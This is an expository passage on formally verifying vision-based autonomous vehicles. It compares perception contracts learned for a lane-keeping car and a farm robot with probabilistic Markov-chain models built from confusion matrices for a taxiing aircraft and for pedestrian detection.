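The contract compares the estimate with the true value, which neither the network nor the controller can access. Astorga and colleagues liken the true value to a ghost variable, which in program verification is a variable that appears in the specification or the proof but not in the program that runs. For example, a proof about a sorting program might use a copy of the original list that the program never stores.

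An ordinary software contract relates a component's input to its output. A perception module's input is an image, but a perception contract does not mention images. As Mitra and colleagues point out, it is therefore not an input-output contract for the network, and tools that verify neural networks cannot check it.

A car on the road therefore cannot check whether its network is currently satisfying the contract. In the one-variable example, an estimate of −0.5 m is acceptable if the true offset is 0.6 m and unacceptable if it is 1.2 m, but the controller receives −0.5 in both cases. On a test track with precise positioning equipment, engineers can compare the estimate with the true offset. For ordinary roads, Miao, Darir and Mitra invert the contract to compute which true states could have produced a given estimate.

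Comparing true values with estimates can catch errors that would be missed by watching whether the test car stays safe. A pair of true and estimated values does not include the car's speed or how wet the road is, so the contract may accept the pair only if it is harmless at every speed and on every surface that the model covers. In one of Astorga and colleagues' simulated scenes, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the controller holds its course instead of steering right. At low speed the car remains within the invariant and an observer would notice nothing wrong, but at higher speed the same estimate breaks the invariant. The contract therefore rejects the estimate even when the test car is driving slowly.

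### Relaxing the invariant near the centre

So far the invariant has been a fixed set of positions. Engineers often want something stronger, namely that the car never moves further from the centre line than it already is. For the one-variable car this means |y′| ≤ |y|. For positive y, the error must then satisfy

−y ≤ e ≤ 9y.

At 10 cm from the line, the network may underestimate the offset by at most 10 cm, and at 1 cm by at most 1 cm. Although the car is safest at the centre, the network must make no error there, because any error moves the car off the line. No real network can do this, so none can satisfy a contract for this requirement.

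Hsieh and colleagues encountered this problem with the GEM car. They required that the combined error V = √(d² + ψ²) never grow, where d is the cross-track error in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. Conformance rates were high in some regions away from the centre and close to zero around it. They relate this to a known result that controllers whose measurements have limited resolution cannot bring a system to rest exactly at its target.

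The repair is to stop asking for progress once the car is close enough. With a threshold ρ, the requirement becomes

|y′| ≤ max(|y|, ρ).

Outside the band of width ρ on either side of the line, the offset still may not grow. Inside it, the car may move about freely as long as it does not leave the band. The permissible errors in metres for the one-variable car, with ρ = 0.3 m in the last column, are as follows:

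| True offset y | Stay within 1.2 m | Never move outwards | Never move outwards beyond 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 to 6 | 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.1 | −5.6 to 6.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| 0.3 | −4.8 to 7.2 | −0.3 to 2.7 | −0.3 to 2.7 |
| 0.6 | −3.6 to 8.4 | −0.6 to 5.4 | −0.6 to 5.4 |
| 1.2 | −1.2 to 10.8 | −1.2 to 10.8 | −1.2 to 10.8 |

With the relaxed requirement, a network whose error never exceeds 0.3 m conforms everywhere. The safety proof still holds. A car that starts within 1.2 m of the line stays within 1.2 m, since neither |y| nor ρ is larger than that. However, the engineers can no longer guarantee that the car settles exactly on the line.

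How far to relax the invariant is a judgement. Astorga and colleagues apply the same formula to V with ρ = 1.0, which raised the number of regions where every training image was safe from 22 to 30 out of 40. For a car aligned with the road, that threshold removes the requirement to make progress anywhere within 1 m of the line, and their cars start no more than 1.2 m from it. The relaxed invariant is therefore much closer to "stay in this area" than to "return to the line". Hsieh and colleagues also tried the plain version, V ≤ 1.27, which contains all their starting states. This removed the patch of poor conformance at the centre, but conformance stayed poor in two corners of the state space, where the car is in real danger because it is far from the line and pointing away from it.

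### Does the contract only rename the missing specification?

The conformance condition still contains the camera function s. The formula for correct perception in the previous section was unusable because nobody can define s, and conformance is the same formula with M(x) in place of a small tolerance around the true value. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes perception contracts as methods that "assume a bound on the accuracy" of the estimator.

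Logically, a perception contract cannot make an unsafe vehicle safe. A contract for an invariant I exists exactly when every step of the real loop from a state in I already ends in I. If that holds, the function that maps each state to the set of estimates the network actually produces there meets both conditions, and if it doesn't, no function can meet them.

But engineers now have to establish something different about the network. The tolerance in the earlier formula was arbitrary, whereas M(x) follows from the controller and the physics, and an estimate can be wrong and still acceptable. Luca Carlone of MIT told Quanta Magazine, "You don't need perfect perception." On the road with worn paint, any network must give a wrong estimate in at least one of two positions, 0.4 m left or 0.4 m right of the centre. But with the one-variable car and the fixed invariant, every estimate between −4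 m and 4 m is acceptable in both positions.

Nor is a contract so permissive that it excludes nothing. The network that always outputs 0 m and 0° passes every test of local robustness. For the GEM car, with the invariant of 1.2 m and 15° from the first section, it violates every possible contract. When the car is 1.2 m left of the line and points 3° to the left, the zero estimate keeps the wheels straight, and one step later the car is 1.5 cm outside the invariant. (The one-variable car has no heading and simply stays where it is on a zero estimate, so there the same network does conform.)

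Conformance is also easier to test than correctness, because a single picture taken from a surveyed position can refute it, but no number of pictures can prove it. Astorga and colleagues call a contract learned from images "conjectured", and Sayan Mitra, who worked on most of these studies, uses the term "statistical guarantee" for this part.

The sceptic's objection is strongest where the true value itself is in doubt, as with how to classify the mattress in the road. Nobody can write a contract for that classification until someone decides which class is correct.

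## Learning contracts for lane keeping from labelled images

For the lane-keeping car, the true value is clear, so a program can compute a contract from labelled images. Hsieh and colleagues published the first method in 2022, and Astorga and colleagues published a second in 2023. Both teams worked mainly at the University of Illinois and tested their methods on the GEM car and LaneNet in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The simulator provides the car's exact position, so each image can be paired with both the true value and LaneNet's estimate of it.

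The images show straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The car is up to 1.2 m from the centre line and points up to 15° to either side. Both teams sampled these states uniformly, so a car at the edge of the range appears as often as one in the middle, although on a real drive the car would be near the middle far more often.

### Circles around the average estimate

Hsieh and colleagues first divide the states into rectangular cells. Each cell covers 0.3 m of position and 6°, 3° or 1.5° of heading, which gives grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells. For a state x in a given cell, the contract is a circle of estimates:

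M(x) = {z : ‖z − (A·t(x) + b)‖ ≤ r}.

Here t(x) is the true distance and heading, and z is an estimate of both. The matrix A and the offset b give the circle's centre, and r is its radius.

The centre is estimated from the images because LaneNet's estimates are biased, and the bias differs from cell to cell, so a circle around the true value would be in the wrong place. Linear regression finds the A and b that best predict the average estimate from the true value. An earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), used at least 300 images per cell for this step.

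The radius comes from the controller and the physics. Gurobi, an optimisation program, searches all states in the cell for the estimate closest to the centre that would break the invariant. The radius is slightly less than the distance from the centre to that estimate. Gurobi may stop just short of the exact answer, so the method also subtracts Gurobi's bound on the gap. The radius is infinite if no estimate can break the invariant, and the circle is empty if the average estimate itself breaks it.

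The one-variable car from the previous section illustrates the calculation. Suppose the network underestimates the offset by 0.3 m on average in the cell from 0.9 m to 1.2 m left of the line. A car at 1.2 m leaves the invariant if the estimate falls below 0 m. The average estimate there is 0.9 m, so the radius can be at most 0.9 m. A car at 0.9 m could tolerate a radius of 2.1 m, but the cell has a single radius, which must be small enough for every position in it. Splitting the cell in half would raise the maximum radius in the half nearer the line to 1.5 m.

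The radius does not depend on how widely the estimates scatter. It is 0.9 m whether they vary by 10 cm or by 3 m around the average.

Finally, the code checker CBMC tests the circles against the controller's actual C program. Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and LaneNet with a function that may return any estimate in the circle, and CBMC checks that every such estimate preserves the invariant. This catches differences between the equations and the code. For instance, the equation for the steering angle contains a division, while the code uses a library function that avoids dividing by zero. All the circles passed. Computing a whole grid took between 5 and 23 minutes.

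### Reading the heatmaps

Hsieh and colleagues then tested the circles on sampled images, again at least 300 per cell, enough to estimate each cell's conformance rate to within about 6 percentage points at 90% confidence. They plotted the rates as heatmaps, with one square per cell and darker shades for higher rates.

In the finest grid, several cells exceed 90%. Smaller cells do better partly because a straight line fits a small piece of LaneNet's behaviour more closely, and partly because a small cell may leave out the state that was limiting the radius. Rates also rose when the test images showed only the two-lane road, since LaneNet's estimates vary less on a single type of road.

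The cells around the centre are blank because the combined error V must not grow, and the tolerance for perception error shrinks to zero there. These blank cells depend more on the chosen requirement than on LaneNet, since they move when the requirement changes and the network stays the same. The 2021 version measured the error as |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)|, which is the size of the steering angle before the limit applies. Its heatmaps have a blank diagonal band where the car is left of the line and points right, or the reverse. A car 1.2 m to the left that points 10.9° to the right lies on this band. It is returning to the line at the angle the steering law sets, so the wheels are straight and the measured error is zero. Any perception error turns the wheels and breaks the requirement, although the car is in no danger. If distance from the line is the only measure, the blank band runs along the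 centre line instead.

Under the barrier invariant, V ≤ 1.27, the remaining blank cells are in the two corners where the car is far from the line and points away from it. LaneNet is in fact unreliable in such positions. Astorga and colleagues report that it often fails when the camera faces away from the lane's centre, and that the controller then steers the car off the road.

However, the circles may make the corners look worse than they are. Consider the outermost corner, with the car 1.2 m to the left and pointing 15° to the left, and suppose the average estimate is correct. With true values the wheels turn 25.9° to the right, but 5.6° is enough to keep V within the barrier. If the distance estimate is correct, the heading estimate may be off by 20°, and if the heading is correct, the distance may be off by 2.2 m. A circle cannot express both limits because it treats an error of 1 m as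 equal to an error of 1 radian, which is 57°. The largest safe radius is 0.35, so the contract excludes distance errors above 35 cm, although errors six times as large would be safe when the heading is correct. Hsieh and colleagues note that their method also works with other shapes, and rescaling the two axes would reduce this problem.

They also drove the simulated car with the circles in place of LaneNet, using the coarsest grid, which fits LaneNet worst, and picking a random estimate from the circle at each step. In 50 runs of 3 seconds each, the car's true tracking error was on average close to its error with LaneNet. The circles are therefore a reasonable rough model of LaneNet, but random picks do not test safety, because safety depends on the worst estimate in the circle.

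Hsieh and colleagues warn that a 95% conformance rate does not mean the car is safe 95% of the time. The car takes ten steps per second, so if 5% of estimates fell outside the circle, that would be one every two seconds on average. Some of these would be harmless, but the proof covers none of them.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the system is safe in the parts of the state space where the conformance rate is high, but this conclusion is too strong. A conforming estimate preserves the invariant for one step, and the next state may lie in a neighbouring cell where LaneNet conforms poorly. The induction holds only if LaneNet conforms in every cell that the car can reach.

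### Decision trees and counterexamples

Astorga and colleagues replace the circle with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in "allowed" or "not allowed". Each test compares a threshold with a true value, an estimate, or the result of adding and subtracting several of these. Trees can describe irregular regions that no circle fits.

The method starts with 24,144 training pairs. For each pair, the Gurobi solver checks whether the car would keep the invariant if it acted on the estimate, and labels the pair harmless or harmful. A learning program then builds a decision tree from the labelled pairs. Ordinary decision-tree learners stop splitting a group once it is mostly harmless or mostly harmful, to avoid overfitting, but this one continues until the tree classifies every training pair correctly.

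The tree now agrees with the training data, but it may allow harmful pairs that no training image produced. So Gurobi searches for an allowed pair that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds the pair to the harmful examples and builds a new tree. This repeats until Gurobi finds no such pair.

Suppose that, for the one-variable car in the same cell, the training errors range from −0.6 m to 0.5 m and are all harmless. With no harmful errors to exclude, the first tree allows every estimate. Gurobi might then return a car at 1.2 m with an estimate of −0.5 m, an error of −1.7 m that moves the car to 1.3 m. If the learning program places its threshold halfway between this error and the nearest harmless one, the next tree requires errors above −1.15 m. Gurobi might then find a car at 0.9 m with an estimate of 15 m, which moves the car to 2.1 m on the other side. The third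 tree allows errors between −1.15 m and 7.3 m. All of these are harmless in this cell, so the search ends after two counterexamples.

In practice, Gurobi also returns the false alarms described in the previous section. A second solver, Z3, identifies them, but a tree accepted when only false alarms remain has no strict proof. The subtracted margin and the separate check with CBMC give the circles better protection against numerical error.

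Astorga and colleagues again used 40 regions and tried two sets of inputs for the tree. The smaller set contains only the errors in distance and heading, so the permitted error cannot depend on where in the region the car is. The larger set contains the true distance and heading and their estimates.

The best result came with four inputs, the relaxed invariant and a speed anywhere between 2.5 and 3 m/s. The method found contracts in all 30 "safe" regions, where every training pair was harmless, and in all 10 "unsafe" regions, where at least one pair was harmful and the contract had to include only the harmless ones. A safe region took about five minutes and 15 rounds on average, though the hardest needed 141 rounds. At a constant 2.8 m/s, which should be easier, the paper's table lists contracts in only 26 of the 30 safe regions, but its text gives the number as 30.

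An unsafe region remains unsafe even if it has a contract. LaneNet has already produced estimates there that break the invariant, and the contract excludes those estimates, so LaneNet does not conform to the contract. The safety theorem requires conformance in every reachable state, so it could apply to this car only if the car never entered any of the ten unsafe regions.

### One learned contract

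Astorga and colleagues print one of their contracts in full. It applies when the car is 0.6 m to 1.2 m left of the line and points roughly 6° to 9° to the right, back towards the line:

- If y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, the contract requires y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415.
- Otherwise, it requires θ + ψ < 0.132.

The true position y is in metres and the true heading θ is in radians. The estimates d and ψ use the opposite sign convention, so y + d is the error in distance and θ + ψ is the error in heading. Both errors are zero when perception is perfect. Positive errors make the car steer too far left, away from the line.

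If the two errors add up to less than 0.163, the contract requires only that the heading error be below 0.132 radians, or 7.6°. The total has no lower limit. The contract allows an estimate that places the car 20 m to the left of the line, because such an estimate only makes the car turn back more sharply. It never allows a total of 0.415 or more. It allows totals from 0.163 up to 0.415 if y + θ − ψ is large enough, which mainly happens when the car is far from the line.

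Suppose the car points 7.5° to the right and the network estimates this heading correctly. The contract then allows the network to underestimate the car's distance from the line by up to 41 cm at 1.2 m, but by only 16 cm at 0.8 m. It seems backwards for the limit to be tighter closer to the line, and safety does not require either limit. Even if the network estimated that the car was exactly on the line, the front axle would move parallel to the road for one step. The car would get no further from the line and its heading error would shrink, so the invariant would hold.

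The odd limits come from the way the tree is built. The learning program has to include the harmless training pairs and exclude the counterexamples, but it does not have to put the boundary exactly where estimates become harmful. Astorga and colleagues think people could not easily write such contracts by hand. This example supports their view, though an engineer would probably not want to write a contract with these limits.

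### How the contracts fare on new images

To test the contracts on new data, Astorga and colleagues recorded 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds, each with at least 400 pairs. They counted a pair as correctly classified if the contract allowed a harmless estimate or excluded a harmful one. With the relaxed invariant and constant speed, the contracts classified 99.9% of pairs correctly in safe regions, whether they used two inputs or four. In unsafe regions, they classified 79.6% correctly with two inputs and 88.6% with four.

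A sound contract excludes every harmful pair, so it can only err by excluding harmless ones. In safe regions, about one pair in a thousand was such a false alarm. In unsafe regions, the rate was about one in five with two inputs and one in nine with four.

These percentages measure how often the contract classifies a pair correctly, not how often LaneNet conforms to the contract. When LaneNet produces a harmful estimate and the contract excludes it, the pair counts as correctly classified, although LaneNet has violated the contract. In principle, a region could score 100% even if half of LaneNet's estimates there were harmful. The high score in safe regions is more encouraging, because harmful estimates were absent from the training data there and, if the contracts are sound, any estimate they allow is both correctly classified and conforming.

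Astorga and colleagues also ran the circle method on their own data. For this comparison they trained both methods on one road, tested them on three, and kept the speed constant and the invariant relaxed.

| | Circles | Trees, two inputs | Trees, four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions solved | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 93.7 s | 97.6 s |
| Harmless training pairs included, safe regions | 94.7% | 100% | 99.98% |
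| Harmless training pairs included, unsafe regions | 50.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, unsafe regions | 56.8% | 96.4% | 96.6% |

The percentages are averages over regions. In the worst unsafe region, the circle included none of the harmless training pairs. The comparison favors the trees because they, unlike the circles, are explicitly designed to include those pairs. The averages may also overstate the trees' performance by leaving out the regions where the search for a contract failed. Still, the gap in unsafe regions is too large for that to explain fully.

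Part of the reason may be the kind of mistake LaneNet makes. In the scene from the previous section where it finds two lanes on a three-lane road, the estimate jumps to a different lane rather than drifting by a few centimetres. If a cell contains many such jumps, the average lies between two clusters of estimates, and a circle around it may miss both, whereas a tree can include one cluster and exclude the other.

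### A robot between crop rows

Both teams repeated their experiments on a small farm robot that drives between rows of crops. It uses a different network, ResNet-18, and hits the plants if it strays more than 38 cm from the middle of the row. Hsieh and colleagues simulated corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Their heatmaps for the robot show the same pattern as those for the car. Cells are blank in two corners and where the tracking error is near zero, and finer grids have higher rates.

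With 7,733 training pairs and four inputs, Astorga and colleagues found contracts in all 25 regions, 11 of them unsafe. With two inputs, they found contracts in only 4 of the 11 unsafe regions, which suggests that the tolerance there depends heavily on the robot's exact position. On 400 new drives, the four-input contracts classified every pair correctly in safe regions and 99.5% in unsafe ones. The robot's steering law is a variant of the car's and uses the same two quantities, so these results are stronger evidence about changing the network than about changing the control problem.

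### Does the proof assume what the images were meant to show?

A sceptic could object that the method is circular, because it fits a bound to the network's own estimates and then uses that bound to prove that the network is safe.

The circle method avoids this because the images determine only the centre, and the radius depends on what the controller can tolerate given that centre. If LaneNet became twice as erratic but its average stayed the same, the circles would stay the same size and the conformance rate would fall. The images therefore provide a test that the network can fail, as it does in the corners.

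The images have more influence on the trees, since each harmless pair helps determine where the boundary runs. But a pair counts as harmless only after Gurobi has checked it against the invariant, and Gurobi also checks the finished tree. More images can therefore change the shape of the contract but cannot make it include an estimate that Gurobi has shown to be harmful.

Li and colleagues later reversed the order for landing aircraft. They also fit the centre by regression, but then choose a radius large enough to cover a fixed share of the observed errors. They then check whether the aircraft would be safe with errors of that size. The network therefore largely conforms by construction, but the safety check can fail. Neither order is circular, because each leaves one of the two conditions to be tested independently of how the set was built.

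*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) raises a more serious objection, that the circle method gives no strong guarantee for the whole system, only an empirical measure of how close the network is to the circles. This is correct, and Hsieh and colleagues say much the same. The 2023 paper derives the network's requirement from the controller and dynamics, without any images. This gives a cleaner requirement, but someone still has to check whether the real network meets it.

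The measure also depends on where the images come from. Both studies used simulated images of straight roads in two kinds of light, and the fitting and test images came from the same simulator. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* notes that work on perception contracts had not examined visual conditions that differ from those used to build the model. The comparison that trained on one road and tested on three is a partial exception, because it changed only the road. Hsieh and colleagues say that engineers could collect the same data with the actual car, at a higher cost.

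## Error probabilities instead of error bounds in aircraft taxiing

A perception contract divides estimates into allowed and forbidden ones, regardless of how often each occurs. At the left edge of the one-variable car's invariant, the contract allows errors from −1.2 m to 10.8 m. A network that errs by −1.2 m there in every picture satisfies the contract, while one that is exact except for an error of −1.5 m in one picture out of a million violates it, even though most engineers would prefer the second network.

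A probabilistic model accounts for these frequencies by replacing the set M(x) with a probability α(z | x) of each estimate z given the true state x. The analysis then calculates how likely the vehicle is to fail, whereas a contract proof shows that it cannot fail.

In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a model for the taxiing aircraft that steers by TaxiNet. They replaced both the camera and the network with a table of observed frequencies. The model therefore does not need a function describing the camera, and the size of the network does not matter because nobody has to analyse its weights.

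### Counting estimates by class

TaxiNet outputs a cross-track error in metres and a heading error in degrees. A frequency table needs a finite number of cases, so the model sorts both numbers into classes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) lists the thresholds for the same system. Cross-track error has five classes, each 3.2 m wide, and the central one runs from −1.6 m to 1.6 m. Heading error has three classes, each about 23° wide, which makes 15 combined states. Exceeding Boeing's limit of 8 m or 35° counts as a failure.

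Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often each true class led to each estimated class. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. They made one for cross-track error and one for heading error. Dividing each count by the total for its true class turns it into a probability:

α(z | x) = C(x, z) / Σ C(x, z′),

where C(x, z) is the number of images with true class x and estimated class z, and the sum runs over all estimated classes z′.

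The central cross-track class has 4,084 images. TaxiNet classified 3,440 of them as centre, 604 as right and 40 as left, which gives probabilities of 84.2%, 14.8% and 1.0%. Errors to the right are 15 times as common as errors to the left. A listing in the paper's appendix swaps the left and right counts.

TaxiNet found the correct cross-track class in 62% of all images and the correct heading class in 70%. Its cross-track accuracy was much higher than 62% in the central class and just under half outside it.

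Class accuracy is a rough measure of perception error. If the plane is 1.5 m from the line and TaxiNet estimates 1.7 m, the estimate counts as wrong although it is off by only 20 cm. If the plane is 1.5 m to the left and TaxiNet estimates 1.5 m to the right, the estimate counts as correct although it is off by 3 m. The model also cannot be used to check the 1.5 m limit that Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues, because it does not distinguish between positions within 1.6 m of the line.

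### A Markov chain for the aircraft

The controller and the aircraft also become discrete. The controller g takes a pair of estimated classes and chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The dynamics f then give the next combined state. The probability of moving from state x to state x′ is

P(x → x′) = Σ α(z | x), summed over all z with f(x, g(z)) = x′.

The probability that the plane moves from x to x′ is the sum of the probabilities of all the estimates that would make the controller steer it there. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Once the plane fails, the model counts it as failed at every later step, so the probability that it is in a failed state after a given number of steps is the probability that it failed at or before that step.

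Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. It takes the chain, a starting state and a number of steps, and calculates the probability of failure by accounting for every possible route. The calculation has no sampling error, unlike an estimate from simulated drives, so all the uncertainty comes from the counts and the assumptions behind the chain.

### Two steps from the centre line

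When a plane is on the centre line and points straight ahead, the controller should leave the wheels straight, and it would if both estimates were correct. The model treats the cross-track and heading errors as independent, so the probability of a pair of estimates is the product of their individual probabilities. The probabilities of the pairs that make the controller turn add up to 0.386, so a plane in the best possible position steers off course about 39% of the time.

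A single wrong turn moves the plane into a neighbouring heading class, and the plane fails only if a second turn in the same direction takes it past 35°. The listing in the appendix gives a probability of 0.0098 for failing this way within two control steps. Dividing this by 0.386, the probability of the first wrong turn, gives 0.025, so the controller repeats a wrong turn in about one case in 39.

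The failure probability of 0.0098 is correct only if the error in the second picture is independent of the error in the first. If both pictures led to the same estimate, the controller would repeat its turn, and the probability of failure would be 0.386.

After three control steps, the probability of over-turning is 0.017 and the probability of leaving the taxiway is 0.0091. No airport would accept an aircraft that over-turns in about one in 60 such attempts. But the model is crude, because each turn changes the heading by a whole class, or about 23°. Watson and colleagues, who use the same discrete aircraft, write that the calculated probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt". The numbers are more useful for comparing versions of the system.

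### Rejecting doubtful images at run time

One such comparison concerns a run-time guard, which decides during operation whether to trust the network's output. Păsăreanu and colleagues based theirs on patterns of neuron activity in TaxiNet that tend to accompany correct outputs. The guard passes 82.1% of the images, and on those, accuracy rises from 62% to 66% for cross-track error and from 70% to 76% for heading error.

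These gains look small, but they reduce the failure probabilities by more than half:

| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Over-turning within two control steps | 0.0098 | 0.0043 |
| Over-turning within three control steps | 0.017 | 0.0076 |
| Leaving the taxiway within three control steps | 0.0091 | 0.0040 |

This improvement would make little difference under a contract, because the network still fails to conform if the guard lets through even one estimate outside the contract's error bounds, however much rarer such estimates have become.

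The guard is not very selective. If both sets of accuracies refer to the same images, TaxiNet correctly classified the cross-track position in about 44% of the rejected images and the heading in about 42%. When the guard rejects an image, the controller has no estimate to act on, so the aircraft has to take another picture or stop. Another picture helps only if it lacks whatever made the guard reject the first. On a dark taxiway, for example, the guard may reject one picture after another.

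### Confidence intervals from the counts

The probabilities in the chain are estimated from a finite number of images. With 4,084 images, the 95% interval for the probability of a correct central estimate is about 84.2% ± 1.1 percentage points, and the interval for the rarer error to the left is about 0.7% to 1.3%. Relative to the probability being estimated, the uncertainty is about a third for the rare error, compared with about a seventieth for the correct estimate. This matters a great deal if the rare errors are the ones that lead to failure.

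Using these intervals to calculate one for the probability of failure is harder, because the probability of each path to failure is a product of several uncertain entries. Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that calculates confidence intervals for properties of Markov chains from observed counts. FACT could not finish within two hours for any horizon beyond N = 4, which covers three control steps. A taxiing aircraft takes far more steps, so the failure probabilities for longer runs have no confidence intervals.

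The intervals also leave out transitions that never occurred in the data, which treats them as impossible even though an unseen error could still have a nonzero probability. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* builds the chain from intervals instead of adding them to a finished model.

### One average for day and dusk

Even exact frequencies would describe only the conditions in which the images were taken. The model assumes that the images are representative of what the aircraft will encounter and that the conditions do not change. Watson and colleagues tested how much this matters by dividing the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet found the correct heading class in 70% of the images overall, but in 91% of the bright ones and 54% of the dark ones.

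For a plane that is centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet got both classes right in 964 bright images and put the heading in the neighbouring negative class in 44. In dark images, it made that heading error more often (621 images) than it got both classes right (499 images).

Watson and colleagues built a Markov chain for each kind of light and ran the aircraft for two stretches of 20 steps. They also ran a pooled version that draws the light at random at every step, in the same proportions as in the dataset. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure when the plane starts in the stated position with at least 90% probability.

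| Light in the two stretches | Centred and straight | Within 4.8 m of the line | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the true figure for a plane that taxis in good light and little more than half the true figure for one that taxis in the dark. An airport that relied only on the pooled figure would either reject a system that works fairly well by day or approve one that fails more than half the time at dusk.

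Even the 3.0% for bright light overstates the risk for a plane that starts centred and straight. Up to a tenth of the starts may be in the worst possible position, where the failure probability is at least 21.5% (last column). That tenth alone accounts for at least 2.1 of the 3.0 percentage points, so a plane that starts centred and straight fails in at most about 1% of cases.

The split by light also matters for whether the two errors are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that a mistake about the cross-track class makes a mistake about the heading class no more or less likely. Watson and colleagues instead count the combined states, and their published counts contradict this assumption for planes that point straight ahead and are in the class next to the centre on the negative side.

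Across bright and dark images, TaxiNet wrongly placed such a plane in the centre in 248 images where it got the heading right and in 804 where it put the heading in the negative class. It got both classes right in 600 images. If cross-track and heading errors were independent, the ratio of 804 to 248 would also hold when the cross-track class is right, giving about 600 × 804 / 248 = 1,945 images with a correct cross-track class and that heading error. But an accuracy of 70% allows only about 3,330 heading errors in the whole dataset, and the counts that Watson and colleagues report already include about 1,740 of them. That leaves about 1,600, fewer than the 1,945 that independence would require.

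Poor light is a plausible reason, since darkness can spoil both estimates at once. Counting combined states solves this problem, but it requires one 15 × 15 table instead of a 5 × 5 and a 3 × 3 table, so the same images have to fill more than six times as many entries.

### The same method for pedestrians

The method of building a Markov chain from a confusion matrix predates the TaxiNet study. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) applied it to a car that must stop if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. At every step, the car classifies what is on the pavement as a pedestrian, another object or nothing, and acts on that label.

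In one of their examples, the network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15. The car starts at a speed of 10 cells per step and can slow down by one unit at a time, so it has to brake at each of the ten steps before the crossing. The labels "pedestrian" and "other object" both make it slow down, but the final step to a standstill needs the correct label. The car therefore stops with probability

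(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

The paper prints 0.895, but the correct value is 0.0895, so the car fails to stop for the pedestrian in more than nine cases out of ten. A car with a top speed of 1 needs only the last label to be right, and it stops with probability 0.67. The network is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety.

The example also has a trade-off between recall and precision, the share of reported pedestrians that are real. Higher recall with lower precision makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when the pavement is empty. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either score cannot satisfy all the requirements.

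A plain confusion matrix treats every object in the dataset as equally important. The later *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) makes two changes. It uses a separate matrix for each range of distances, because detectors find nearby objects more easily. It also counts statements that matter to the planner, such as "there is a pedestrian", instead of individual objects. If the detector finds four of five people waiting at a crossing, an ordinary matrix records a miss, but the car would stop anyway, and the new matrix records a correct answer.

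These matrices gave less pessimistic results than ordinary ones when tested with the YOLOv3 detector on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The analysis still assumes that nothing around the car moves and that the car locates objects perfectly. These are strong assumptions for pedestrians, who may step into the road.

Engineers can also run the calculation backwards. *Pacti* (2023), a tool for working with contracts between components, derives bounds on the entries of a confusion matrix from the probability with which the whole system must meet its requirement. The detector's designers can then check on a test set whether it meets these bounds. These bounds are also a contract, but they limit how often errors occur instead of how large they are.

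### What each kind of model can prove

Probabilities remain useful when a network violates its contract. If a car can enter the regions where LaneNet is unsafe, a contract cannot show whether failures occur once an hour or once a year. Watson and colleagues give this as their reason for using probabilities.

Engineers can also use the numbers to decide where to improve a system or restrict its use. Watson and colleagues analysed a model racing car that estimates its position by laser scanner. With correct estimates, its controller completes every section of track, so all failures come from perception. If the car has at least a 90% probability of starting from a good position, it fails with probability 0.338 over four left turns and 0.069 over four right turns. Watson and colleagues suggest that the car might be acceptable on a clockwise track but needs more work before it drives anticlockwise.

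Contracts have the advantage over long periods. An invariant covers a drive of any length, whereas a small probability of failure in each stretch adds up. For TaxiNet in bright light, Watson and colleagues prove that the probability of failure over k stretches of 20 steps is at most

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ,

provided the distribution of starting states has a failure probability of at most 1% in the first stretch. The bound is 9.6% for ten stretches and 63% for a hundred. If the light may switch between bright and dark in any order, the best figure they report per stretch is 30.6%, and the bound reaches 52% after only two. These are upper bounds, and the true probabilities may be lower. For the racing car on straight track, the figure per stretch is zero, so the bound stays at zero for any number of stretches. In that case the probabilistic proof does the same work as an invariant.

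If TaxiNet conformed to a contract in both bright and dark light, it would also not matter how many hours of each the aircraft met, or whether errors came singly or in runs. The errors in its two estimates would not have to be independent either, because a contract limits them jointly. Păsăreanu and colleagues have to make an assumption about each of these points to calculate their probabilities. Some of the same researchers later derived the weakest requirement on TaxiNet without using images, and that requirement does not depend on frequencies either.

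Rare errors that are missing from the test images affect the two approaches differently. Suppose TaxiNet makes a dangerous error in one picture out of 100,000, and none of the test images shows it. If these errors occur independently, they add at most 40/100,000, or 0.04 percentage points, to the probability of failure over 40 steps. But if a contract forbids the error, TaxiNet does not conform to the contract, and the proof does not cover the aircraft.

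## Verifying against a learned model of the camera

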